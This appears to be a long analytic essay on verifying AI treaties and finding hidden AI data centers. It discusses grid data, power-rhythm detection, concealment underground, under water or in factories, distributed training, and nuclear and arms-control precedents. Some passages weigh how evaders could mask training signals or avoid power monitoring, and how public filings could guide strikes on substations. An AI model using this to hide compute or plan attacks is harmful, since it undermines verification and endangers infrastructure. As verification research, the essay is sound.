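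Grid operators withhold information for a different reason, to protect their customers' data. ERCOT tracks the monthly peak of every large load, but its *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) merges any category that has fewer than five customers. The published totals show that ERCOT had approved 8,876 MW of large loads to start drawing power, but their individual monthly peaks added up to only 3,998 MW. Treating approved capacity as running capacity would have overestimated the total by more than a factor of two.

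Grid records for much of the United States may soon become more detailed. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) told six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for customers of 50 MW or more. Among other changes, it wants operators to publish searchable data on specific large loads before they connect, according to White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*. FERC later extended the deadline for responses to mid-November (Howland, 2026). The orders do not cover ERCOT's region, which includes Abilene, but Latitude Media notes that a Texas law requires new transparency rules for large customers by December 2026.

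### What an outsider can read about China

A Chinese analyst can look up the size of Abilene's turbines on a Texas government website. Epoch AI's written evidence for Huawei's Horinger campus was much more limited. It consisted of a local government notice of a completion filing for one building and an occupancy rate for the whole district.

The notice shows that Chinese authorities publish some useful records. But Epoch AI finds that rules on publishing permits vary widely between countries, and that without these documents it cannot predict a site's development as far ahead, especially before construction starts. American records can give a rival two years' warning of a new campus, while an outsider may have no evidence of a Chinese site with no early filings until the ground is cleared.

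Because the United States is more open, China can check American claims about expansion more easily than the United States can check Chinese ones, so Washington gets less reassurance than Beijing does. The difference helps an attacker less, since a finished campus is visible in either country.

### Finding small sites from the grid

Images and permits will probably miss some small sites, and a developer could in principle split a training run among many such sites. In this approach, called distributed training, each group of chips works on its own copy of the model and exchanges updates with the others from time to time. Parshall calls each group an island and examines whether electricity data could reveal islands as small as 16 H100s. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would let clusters up to about that size go unregistered.

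At the usual 1 kW per chip, plus 60% for cooling, an island draws about 26 kW:

16 chips × 1 kW × 1.6 ≈ 26 kW

A load of about 25 kW is only 1/400 of the 10 MW at which satellite detection becomes reliable, but it is about as much as 20 average American households use. A house using that much all year would stand out, so Parshall expects a covert operator to use commercial or industrial premises.

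About 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kW. To pick out an island among them, Parshall also uses the load factor:

Load factor = average load ÷ peak load

Most businesses use far less power at night, so their load factor is typically about 0.5. An island runs around the clock, so its load factor is close to 1. In a sample of 796 metered buildings that averaged at least 50 kW, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. If the same share held nationally, about 3,700 of roughly 490,000 buildings of that size would look suspicious, few enough for inspectors to visit. But the sample is mostly university and public buildings, so the true number could be quite different.

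This test works only if the island has its own meter. If the operator takes power without paying for it, the utility can look for the loss by comparing meters at different points on the grid. Electricity flows from a substation along feeder lines to the customers, and the amounts should balance:

Unmetered load = power entering the line − power recorded by customers' meters − normal losses

If the reading of an upstream meter minus the readings of the customer meters downstream suddenly rises by 26 kW, something has probably switched on that no customer meter records. Parshall tested how clearly such a step would show, using recordings from the California Institute of Technology campus. At a single meter carrying about 1 MW, ordinary equipment caused daytime jumps of 30 to 53 kW, which could hide the step. After Parshall subtracted the downstream readings, a 26 kW step was five to seven times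 the background noise, even during the day.

This kind of detection is easier on a campus than across a national grid. The United States has about 200,000 feeder lines, and one false alarm a day on each would produce six million a month. Parshall found no public recordings from the instruments that utilities normally use on these lines, so the instruments' precision for this purpose is untested.

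### The precedent in British Columbia

British Columbia has tried something similar on a real grid, where illegal cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year from the provincial utility, BC Hydro, by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates from police records of the lamps in raided buildings that there were about 4,000 sites, each drawing 20 to 40 kW, which is close to the load of a 16-chip island. Counting the power used for ventilation and cooling would lower the estimate to between 1,200 and 1,700 sites, each with a larger load.

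British Columbia required BC Hydro to install a system that could estimate the size and location of unknown loads. By December 2015, the utility was comparing supply with customers' use through 9,116 measurement points, most of them on devices it already had. It reported that electricity theft had fallen by more than 80%.

Comparing feeders with customer meters contributed little to that early fall in theft, which began in 2012, because BC Hydro only started connecting the necessary devices in October 2014. Most of the fall came from smart meters and the analysis of customer and transformer data. The case shows that a determined utility can find hidden loads of about the right size, but it is weaker evidence for the feeder method in particular. The growers were also stealing electricity, whereas an operator who paid for it would have left no gap between the supply and the bills.

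### How many inspections it would take

An operator could also put an island inside a factory or large office and let the host pay the electricity bill. Parshall assumes that electricity data alone could not reveal the island's steady load if the host used at least five times as much electricity. About 235,000 American sites are large enough to hide a 16-chip island this way. Inspectors would have to visit a random sample of them.

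For a campaign lasting two years, the number of visits is:

Inspections per year = N × [1 − (1 − g)^(1/S)] ÷ 2d

N is the number of possible hosts, S is the number of sites the operator uses, g is the inspectors' target probability of finding at least one of those sites, and d is the probability that a visit to a site detects it. The results below assume 16-chip islands and g = 95%. FLOP is the number of arithmetic operations in the whole training run.

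| Size of training run | Covert sites | Inspections per year if every visit succeeds | If half succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 24,112 | 48,224 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | 2,649 | 5,297 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | 267 | 534 |

Larger runs are easier to catch because they need more sites, and inspectors have to find only one. Most of these inspection counts look manageable, since OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. If inspectors did not know how large the islands were, the number of inspections needed to catch a 10^26 FLOP run would rise to about 6,700.

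The result also depends on what size of training run matters. On Parshall's assumptions, 131 islands would need two years to complete 10^26 FLOP. Abilene could do the same amount of computation in about a day and a half if it used its chips as efficiently. Such a covert network might still break a treaty that banned runs of this size, but it would add very little to the computing capacity of a country that already had a campus like Abilene.

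Newer chips make small islands harder to find. Two of Nvidia's more recent liquid-cooled servers can match 16 H100s on about 15 kW, although liquid cooling needs equipment that most offices don't have.

Two of Parshall's assumptions limit what the method could do between rival states. The first is that the grid data can be trusted. That is reasonable when a government is looking for a private evader on its own territory, but a government that was hiding an island itself could alter the readings before handing them over. The second, used in the inspection estimates, is that someone has the authority to enter thousands of American businesses.

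Governments use electricity data this way at home. In 2021 China's national planning agency ordered analysis of abnormal electricity use to find cryptocurrency mines, after the state grid company in Sichuan had flagged 26 projects for closure. That September, Cambridge researchers' data still put 22.3% of Bitcoin's computing in China. Evidently, even a government with access to data from the whole grid had not stopped every mine, and a foreign government would have had none of that data.

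Parshall also leaves aside power that never passes through the grid, which can be a large amount at a big site. Abilene's gas turbines, for example, have an initial capacity of 360 MW, a figure Cleanview took from permit documents.

### The rhythm of a training run

Power measurements might also help show what a data center's chips are doing, which even a complete count of data centers would not. During a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then exchange their results before the next step. They draw more power while calculating than while communicating, so the whole site's load rises and falls, typically about once a second. Inference, in which a finished model responds to users' requests, has no such steady rhythm because the requests arrive at irregular times.

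Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a data center's supply cable could pick up that rhythm. A simple search for one fixed frequency detected 98% of runs when the rhythm was perfectly steady, but only 23% when it drifted moderately, as it does when a slow chip delays the others. They therefore used a method for tracking a changing frequency, borrowed from sonar and gravitational-wave research.

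The method divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strongly each frequency stands out in every piece. It then looks for the path through the frequencies with the highest score:

Score = (total strength along the path − penalty for changes in frequency) ÷ number of pieces

Training produces a strong path that changes slowly, so it scores well. Random fluctuations can be briefly strong, but following them requires large jumps, which the method penalizes. With the threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate, the method detected at least 96% of training runs.

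The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. The meter also has to belong to the verifier and resist tampering, because the method assumes the operator cannot change the readings. An operator could try to disguise the rhythm, but the most effective attempt Kimpson and colleagues tested needed 93% more computing for the same result in a small experiment. The method still caught 87% of such runs within a day.

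Kimpson and colleagues simulated all the power traces. The training part of the simulation uses published measurements, but they had to build their own model of inference and have not checked it against a real data center. The speed of the rhythm is also uncertain. They searched for rhythms of 0.3 to 1.7 cycles a second, or one cycle every 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, while three real training jobs that Parshall examined repeated only every 10 to 16 seconds. Those jobs used 16 chips or fewer and may not be representative of a large campus, but a verifier would probably want to search a wider range.

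A detection also does not prove that training took place, because processing a large batch of documents with a finished model can create a similar rhythm, and so can the chips' power management. The method does not show how large a detected run was, which would matter under a treaty that allowed small training runs but banned large ones.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart judged that classifying chips' workloads from their power use was "likely difficult" when a well-resourced state was trying to deceive the verifier. The new results suggest that this judgment was somewhat too pessimistic for large, synchronized training runs, but only a test on a working data center could overturn it.

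### Who could collect the data, and what an attacker would gain

A data center's owner can measure power at every level down to the individual chip. The utility sees the site's total draw from the grid. Smart meters at American businesses usually record every 15 minutes or every hour, which is often enough to calculate a load factor but far too slow to show power use that rises and falls once a second.

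Utilities may soon have faster measurements. According to White & Case, the same FERC orders would have large customers pay for real-time monitoring and for phasor measurement units, which record voltage and current many times a second. Parshall used recordings from one such unit that took 120 readings a second. FERC wants the units to help keep the grid stable, but their data might also show when a site was training a model.

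A treaty inspector would need the host country's permission to install an independent meter. A hostile state without that permission can read public filings, but would probably have to break into a utility's or grid operator's computers to get detailed load data.

The filings are more useful to an attacker who wants to destroy a campus. They give its address, and sometimes its layout, before satellite images show much. They can also identify the substation that supplies it, where an attacker could cut the power instead of hitting the data halls. Satellite images show substations too, but usually not their capacity or whether on-site turbines could keep the chips running without them. Public descriptions of Abilene give the capacities of both its substations and the approximate month each building started up.

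Deleting such details from future permits would make an attack somewhat harder to plan but would not hide a finished campus. It would also remove some evidence a rival could use to check claims about planned expansion.

Load data would matter more to an attacker who wanted to stop a particular training run, because the rhythm of electricity use could reveal which campus was hosting it. Inspectors for a treaty that limited training would need the same information. They could keep the raw readings secret and release only the result for each site, but a list of the sites where they had detected training would still show an attacker where to strike.

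## Whether a large AI data center can be hidden

An owner can hide a data center's existence, its purpose, or its vital parts, such as the power supply, the cooling and the halls that hold the chips. A data center that passes for a factory distorts a treaty partner's chip count as much as one that nobody has noticed. If an attacker already knows the address, hiding the vital parts has the most effect.

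### What remains visible at each size

Koopmanschap and Barten compare four sizes of data center, assuming that nobody is trying to hide them.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What an outsider could notice | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | The same kinds of equipment as at 10,000, on ten times the scale | High |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place beside a small building, and a load the utility can see | Mostly detectable |
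| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers of the kind that hospitals and hotels use | Hard to distinguish |
| 100 | 100 kW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | No distinctive sign |

The number of candidates also rises when the search includes smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, and the sites in the second group are hard to tell apart from millions of ordinary businesses.

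Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think a site at the upper end would be difficult to hide. They give no probability and acknowledge that researchers have barely studied concealment. Rahman (2026) is more definite and says in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that frontier-scale data centers cannot be hidden because they use too much power and land. The two views are compatible if "frontier-scale" means a campus like Stargate Abilene, which has ten times the capacity of the largest hidden site that Koopmanschap and Barten consider.

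A site with a tenth of Abilene's capacity could still matter. Parshall calculates that about 20,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in two years. At the same efficiency, 100,000 would need about five months. A run of 10^27 FLOP is ten times the size at which California's AI safety law begins to apply.

The lower figure of 10,000 rests on Clymer's image classifier alone, so it remains unclear how well anyone could find a disguised site. The figure will also go out of date, because a site's cooling gives it away, and cooling depends on power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that chip performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, a 10 MW building that holds 10,000 H100-equivalents today could hold about 26,000 in two years without looking any different. A detection threshold in megawatts would stay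 accurate for longer.

### How many chips could be missing

Analysts can use chip sales to estimate a limit on hidden capacity without seeing any buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's estimate that 20.2 million leading AI chips exist, of which Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to named companies. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million were attributed to Chinese customers as a group and 3.36 million to various other owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. They use a million as a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster, since it could not contain more chips than are missing.

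These figures probably measure H100-equivalents rather than physical chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, about 25% of the world's total, which implies a world total of about 20 million.

A bound of a million H100-equivalents rules out very little, since that is roughly the capacity of Abilene. Several hundred megawatts of cooling is hard to hide, and this limits the size of a single site much more tightly.

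The estimate of one million is also a judgment about what further tracing would find. Many of the "other" owners are ordinary businesses. According to Epoch AI, they include smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, which has 850 MW of active data center capacity, and government-backed projects, which accounted for about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. This suggests that the number of chips whose owners would remain unknown could be well below a million.

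Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mostly because the share of smuggling that investigators detect is unknown. The article also cites Bloomberg's reporting on Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 shows that the location of chips can be unknown even when their buyer is known, though it doesn't prove that the chips went to China.

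Smuggled chips can leave traces in customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Such a gap shows that equipment moved, but not where it ended up.

The bound's most serious weakness is that it counts chips whose owner is unknown. Epoch AI does not track which country or building the chips are in. A government could therefore put chips that belong to a well-known national company in a secret site without changing the ownership figures. The bound is more useful against a private group that has to buy its chips covertly.

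It also needs constant updating. The 20.2 million total is for about the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to another 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

### Under water

A data center on the seabed would be invisible to satellite cameras. Microsoft ran one off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020, in a sealed steel capsule that held 864 servers and drew 240 kW. The Chinese company Highlander now operates commercial ones off the island of Hainan. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents this way.

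Such a site would need 150 to 200 MW. At 2 MW per capsule, which is more than any fully submerged capsule has been verified to draw, it would need 75 to 100 capsules spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed. Neither power nor cooling would be a serious problem, because existing submarine cables carry far more than 200 MW and seawater removes heat well.

Maintenance is the main obstacle to running a training cluster in a sealed capsule. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s was interrupted unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would be interrupted about every half hour. Technicians often fix network faults by cleaning a fiber or reseating a connector, which nobody can do once the capsule is sealed. Fewer than 1% of the servers in Microsoft's capsule failed, about an eighth of the rate on land, but they contained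 no GPUs and did not need the dense optical network of a training cluster. A state could install a lot of spare equipment instead of making repairs, but that would take a lot of money and time.

The heat would probably not give the site away in open water. The expected warming is:

Temperature rise = heat released ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of site × depth of mixing)

Teague and colleagues estimate that 150 MW of heat would warm a calm lake by about 0.7°C, or by 2.4°C in summer, when only the top layer mixes. A satellite might detect that. In most coastal waters, currents would spread the heat until the warming was smaller than the sea's natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5°C. HotSat-2 takes sharp images, but in an infrared band poorly suited to measuring sea temperature.

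Sound would travel further. Transformers hum at 100 or 120 Hz, twice the frequency of the power supply, and a floating listening device could probably pick this up from 5 to 20 km away. But the device would usually have to be inside the other country's territorial waters, which extend 22 km from the coast. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations make the same hum, so an underwater vehicle with sonar might then have to confirm what was there. Such surveys would look like spying unless a treaty allowed them.

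A rival would have a better chance of noticing the site during construction. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle large power cables. Commercial ships broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can spot those that have switched their transponders off. The steel capsules would come from a limited number of shipyards, which satellites can also watch. But a rival would have to be watching at the time. A state could have laid the cable before a treaty took effect, or passed it off as part of a commercial project, although repair ships would probably keep returning to the site.

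Teague and colleagues conclude that underground sites or ordinary-looking industrial buildings are more likely hiding places than underwater sites, because staff can reach the chips, equipment arrives in normal shipments, and construction needs no specialized fleet. This seems right on cost and practicality, but they modeled detection only for the underwater case, so their ranking relies on their judgment of the alternatives. A rival that found an underwater site could also damage it easily. The explosions that wrecked the Nord Stream gas pipelines in 2022 showed how hard it can be to establish who carried out such an attack.

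### Under ground or behind a factory

Building a data center underground hides the data halls and their size, but not the entrances, roads, excavated rock and power supply. Satellites can see many of these, but mines and tunnels have them too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that methods for detecting underground construction may not be able to distinguish a data center from other underground projects. A rival might therefore know about the digging for years without knowing its purpose.

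Vibration sensors can detect underground pumps and compressors. However, Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the sensors have to be close to the site, which makes them useful for confirming a suspicion but not for searching a country. Damping could also weaken the signal.

Heat is harder to contain, because the 130 MW or more from a site with 100,000 H100s would have to leave through air shafts or water outlets, no matter how deep the chips were. Cost is another limit. *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* (Miller, 2026) describes bunkers as an expensive niche, though the drone strikes on Amazon data centers in 2026 increased interest in them.

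A large factory could hide a data center's purpose without tunneling, because heavy industry already has substations, cooling equipment and a steady load. Under Parshall's five-to-one rule, a site with 20,000 H100s, which draws 32 MW, would need a host that uses about 160 MW. About fifty industrial sites in the United States are that large, including refineries, steel mills and chip factories, so inspectors could visit them all. A site with 100,000 H100s would need a host that uses about 800 MW.

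That count covers only the United States. China makes more than half the world's steel and aluminum, so it probably has many more suitable hosts, and a foreign government would not have their electricity records. Hiding a data center's purpose this way looks much easier at 20,000 H100s than at 100,000.

### Power generated on site

Koopmanschap and Barten consider generating power on site a relatively straightforward way for a data center of any size to evade power monitoring. They say it may also attract less suspicion as ordinary data centers generate their own power.

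The generators are harder to hide. A site with 100,000 H100s would need about five gas turbines like those at Abilene, with exhaust stacks and a fuel supply. Moving them a short distance doesn't help much, since 404 Media still reported on the turbines that xAI put across the state line in Mississippi for its Colossus 2 data center. At an industrial plant, according to Parshall, the evidence would be in the plant's energy balance, because American plants report their generation every month and a plant that diverted power would sell less electricity or make fewer goods.

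A small nuclear reactor would need neither stacks nor a steady supply of fuel. Some aircraft carriers have reactors that can produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes substantial covert generation as possible. But reactors typically turn only about a third of their heat into electricity, so the site would have to get rid of roughly three times as much heat as one that took the same power from the grid.

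### Many small sites in place of one

Distributed training would remove the large building altogether. Rahman wrote a simulator to estimate what this would cost an evader who used sites of no more than 16 H100-equivalents, joined by ordinary internet connections, and had two years to finish. It applies two corrections to the raw amount of computation:

Useful computation = raw computation × distribution efficiency × model-size penalty

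The efficiency factor accounts for copies of the model diverging between updates and for errors from compressing the updates. The size penalty arises because the model has to fit into the memory of one or two small sites, so the evader trains a small model for much longer than would be ideal. The first column below includes the efficiency losses, and the last includes both corrections.

| Training run (FLOP) | Sites | Hardware cost | Equivalent run in one efficient cluster |
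|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The largest of these runs would use about 75,000 H100s and produce a model roughly comparable to one trained with as much computation as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The run would break a treaty that capped training at 10^25 FLOP, but it would be a very expensive way to catch up with a rival.

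The number of sites is highly uncertain. Using a modified version of the same simulator and assuming connections ten times as fast, Parshall estimated that 10^26 FLOP would take only 298 sites under the same memory limit, or 131 with unlimited memory. Real runs have been far too small to settle the number. The largest that Rahman cites used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about 200 times less than 10^26, and the simulator's efficiency factors come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model.

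A distributed operation can still be exposed through its purchases and its people. Someone has to buy the chips, rent the premises and send technicians to the sites, and any of these people could talk. Rahman rates whistleblower programs as highly effective against a private evader but weak against a state, which can pay for the hardware secretly and punish informers. Monitoring internet traffic would help very little in either case, because the updates are small and encrypted.

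*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that frontier training could become harder to detect physically within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling. This concern is reasonable for treaties with low limits. At the largest scale, the cost of the extra chips that distributed training needs is still a strong reason to build a campus instead. But even an inefficient network of sites is a poor target for an attacker, because newer training methods can continue after some of the sites are lost.

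### How long two nuclear secrets lasted

States have tried to hide large industrial sites before. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that the older nuclear inspection system, which focused on sites that states had declared, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Every weapons program involved was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon, but the inspectors relied heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies.

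Syria began building a reactor at al-Kibar, in its eastern desert, in about 2001. American analysts noticed the building in satellite images but could not tell what it was for. A false roof and outer walls concealed its resemblance to a North Korean reactor. It also had no cooling tower, a feature analysts would normally look for. Instead, buried pipes were to bring water from the Euphrates and return it.

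Israeli intelligence identified a nuclear reactor in Syria from photographs taken inside the building, which it obtained in early 2007. Israeli aircraft destroyed the building that September. Syria denied that it had been a reactor, cleared the rubble and put up another building in its place. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) did not conclude until 2011 that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor.

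The reactor's purpose had therefore stayed hidden for about six years. By common estimates, it would have produced about 25 MW of heat, similar to a data center with 15,000 to 20,000 H100s. But Israel destroyed it before it ran, so nobody knows whether the hidden cooling would have kept it from being detected once warm water was flowing into the river. A covert data center would have to hide its heat from its first day of operation.

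Iran built its enrichment plant at Fordow inside a mountain near Qom. Iran said the project began in 2007, although the IAEA had satellite images of construction there from as early as 2002. It disclosed the plant to the agency in September 2009, four days before the American, British and French leaders announced it publicly. Their intelligence services had been following it for years, so Iran's main rivals knew about the plant before the public did.

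Inspectors visited Fordow within weeks of its disclosure, and a 2015 agreement stopped enrichment there, but Iran resumed it in 2019. In June 2025, nearly 16 years after the disclosure, the United States dropped twelve of its heaviest conventional bombs on the plant. Depth had protected the machinery from most weapons, but the plant needed air from the surface, and the Pentagon said the bombs were aimed at two ventilation shafts, which Iran had covered with concrete a few days earlier. The war also left inspectors unable to verify where Iran's highly enriched uranium was.

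In both cases, satellites photographed the construction before outsiders had established its purpose, and in Syria a human source or stolen material confirmed it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly treats satellite images as a less robust supplement to methods such as whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence work.

An AI developer might not need six years of secrecy. Rahman uses a formula for the longest training run worth starting, beyond which a later run with better chips, better methods and more money would overtake it:

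Longest useful run = 1 ÷ (growth rate of hardware + growth rate of algorithms + growth rate of spending)

The answer is about four and a half months at current growth rates, and about two years under a treaty that slowed progress. If a covert data center stayed hidden as long as al-Kibar did, it could finish several runs before anyone exposed it. But construction would take up part of that time. The two nuclear cases also cannot show how often such secrets last, because they are known only because the secrets came out.

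### Camouflage at a known address

Concealment is much less useful for a campus that rivals have already located. The buildings can't move, and camouflage won't stop a missile that steers by coordinates. Covering the cooling equipment now would not remove it from images rivals collected during construction. New halls and later equipment changes are easier to hide.

Camouflage could still protect a data center's vital parts. An attacker who did not know which substation fed which hall, or which halls held working chips, would need more weapons and would find the result harder to predict. But cooling equipment has to release heat, which limits how well anyone can cover it, and thermal images may show which units are running.

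Decoy halls might make an attacker waste weapons. The United States once planned to do something similar by secretly moving 200 MX nuclear missiles among 4,600 shelters, so that the Soviet Union could not tell which shelters held them. Chips in liquid-cooled racks can't be moved around like that, so a decoy hall would have to stay convincing for years.

An empty shell would cost less than a tenth as much as an equipped building, judging by the figures for Abilene. But a hall without working cooling would not fool anyone for long, and Cottier and Bye disregarded two such buildings at Horinger. Adding and running chillers would raise the cost.

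If the decoys did work, they would also mislead rivals trying to judge the owner's strength. An analyst who counted ten halls where only five held chips would report twice the real capacity, and the rival might speed up its own program or prepare for an attack. The owner could correct the mistake by admitting which halls were empty, but an attacker would then know which ones to ignore.

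## Theories of when observation calms rivals and when it invites attack

Most theory about how observation affects rivals comes from the study of nuclear weapons and arms control. It is typically about missile bases, which can retaliate if they survive an attack. Several of its conclusions change for AI data centers because they can't retaliate.

### The fear of being struck first

The economist Thomas Schelling analyzed the basic problem in a RAND Corporation paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), which became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In his example, an armed householder goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot first solely because he fears the other is about to shoot in self-defense.

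Schelling turned this into a game between two players, which can stand for two states. If neither attacks, each gets a payoff of 1. A state that attacks alone gets h and its victim gets −h. If both attack at once, each gets 0. Each state also has a known probability, P, of attacking when it shouldn't, perhaps through error or irrationality. A state does better by holding back if its rival's P meets this condition:

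P < 1 − h

In Schelling's example h is 0.5, so the limit on P is 50%. If P is 20% on both sides, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking is worth 0.4. If P is 80% on both sides, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking is worth 0.1, so both attack.

Schelling wanted to know whether fear would build step by step as each side worried about the other's worry. In his model, it did so only when he added imperfect warning systems. Without them, two rational states either both held back or both attacked. A state that fears a surprise attack can set its warning system to react to weaker evidence. It is then less likely to miss a real attack but more likely to launch its own by mistake, which gives its rival a reason to make its own system more sensitive.

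Observation should lower a rival's estimate of P if it shows that no attack is coming. Schelling wrote of assuring a rival "through his own eyes," and cited Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal. But observation can also provide target data that makes a first strike more effective, which raises h. If h rose from 0.5 to 0.7, the limit on P would fall from 50% to 30%, so a smaller suspicion would be enough to start a war.

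Schelling thought the greatest danger came from retaliatory forces that a first strike could destroy. He imagined a victim that needed 100 surviving missiles to retaliate adequately, and an attacker whose missiles each had a 50% chance of destroying one of the victim's. The attacker would need about 200 missiles to reduce the victim's arsenal from 200 to 100, but about 2,400 to reduce it from 800 to 100. Larger arsenals on both sides could therefore make a first strike harder.

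This concern also made Schelling wary of some kinds of inspection. Once missiles are accurate enough to destroy any target whose location is known, a state has to hide its retaliatory forces, and constant inspection would reveal where they are. Inspectors could also discover a temporary weakness. Schelling recalled that hurricane winds had once immobilized a large share of America's B-36 bombers. An enemy that learned of this at the time would have known it had a few days to attack.

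Schelling also distinguished between inspection that catches a state in a lie and inspection that lets an honest state prove it is telling the truth. A system that is poor at catching lies could still be valuable in a crisis, when a government falsely suspected of preparing an attack would want to cooperate. He therefore suggested building more inspection capacity than a treaty needed in normal times. For AI, this could mean installing independent power meters that a government could switch on if a rival accused it of a secret training run.

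Schelling's argument about first strikes assumes that the vulnerable target is something its owner would use to retaliate. Destroying Stargate Abilene would not destroy any American missiles, so its vulnerability does not give Washington the same reason to strike first. China also could not protect its own data centers by destroying American ones, since the weapons that threaten Chinese data centers are elsewhere. This would change if armed forces came to depend on a few campuses for command or targeting.

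Schelling compared the nuclear balance to an exchange of hostages, in which each side could destroy what the other valued but not the forces that would retaliate. Exposed data centers could be hostages of this kind, as cities were. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed arrangement in which states hold back from a bid for AI dominance because rivals would sabotage it, relies on a similar vulnerability. But destroying a city would not have removed the enemy's missiles, whereas destroying a data center might slow the AI program that the attacker fears. The attacker would therefore have a reason to strike even if it did not expect to be attacked.

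### Monitoring that is revealing enough, but not too revealing

Rivals could reduce that motive by agreeing to limit their AI programs. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states seldom make such agreements, even though arms races cost both sides so much, because monitoring has to reveal enough to catch cheating but not so much that it weakens the monitored state. They call this the transparency–security trade-off.

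In their model, state A worries that state B will arm. In each period, A either offers B a settlement or takes a costly action, such as attacking B or building up its own forces. B chooses whether to admit monitors and whether to arm in secret. If B admits no monitors, A has to rely on its own intelligence. An agreement could save both states the cost of arming and conflict, but B will keep to it only if:

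δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

Here τ is the chance that A detects an attempt to arm, and λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds within one period. S is the total benefit of the agreement compared with what the two states would get after it broke down. G is what B would gain by becoming armed rather than being caught and punished, and k is the cost of the attempt. The states value the next period δ times as much as the present one, where δ is below 1.

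The left side is the reward that B could lose, multiplied by the chance that A discovers its cheating. A discovers it by detecting the attempt or when B succeeds, since the model assumes that A immediately learns about completed weapons. The right side is B's expected gain from cheating.

The condition sets a minimum for τ, and this minimum is higher if B could arm quickly or would gain a lot by arming. If A can reach the minimum with satellites and spies, the two states can make an agreement without inspections. Otherwise B has to let in monitors, who may learn things that would help A in a war.

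A second condition therefore sets a maximum for τ. The agreement has to be worth at least as much to A as attacking with what it has learned, and at least as much to B as expelling the monitors and arming openly. If the minimum τ exceeds this maximum, no agreement is possible. Coe and Vaynman find similar results when both states can arm.

In the model, some agreement would always be possible if monitoring revealed nothing militarily useful, no matter how tempted B was to cheat. So distrust alone does not explain why arms control is rare.

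Coe and Vaynman support the theory with historical cases. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They did not limit air and land forces, where limits would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks were.

Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996, but it still obstructed inspectors, especially at presidential palaces and the offices of the agency that protected Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

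The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty succeeded after negotiators narrowed the inspections. The United States had first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere," then realized it couldn't accept them at its own sites. It later proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

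Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40% of all military spending over the past two centuries. This shows that the cases were important, but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Domestic politics may matter too. According to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman now argues that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make agreements between adversaries possible.

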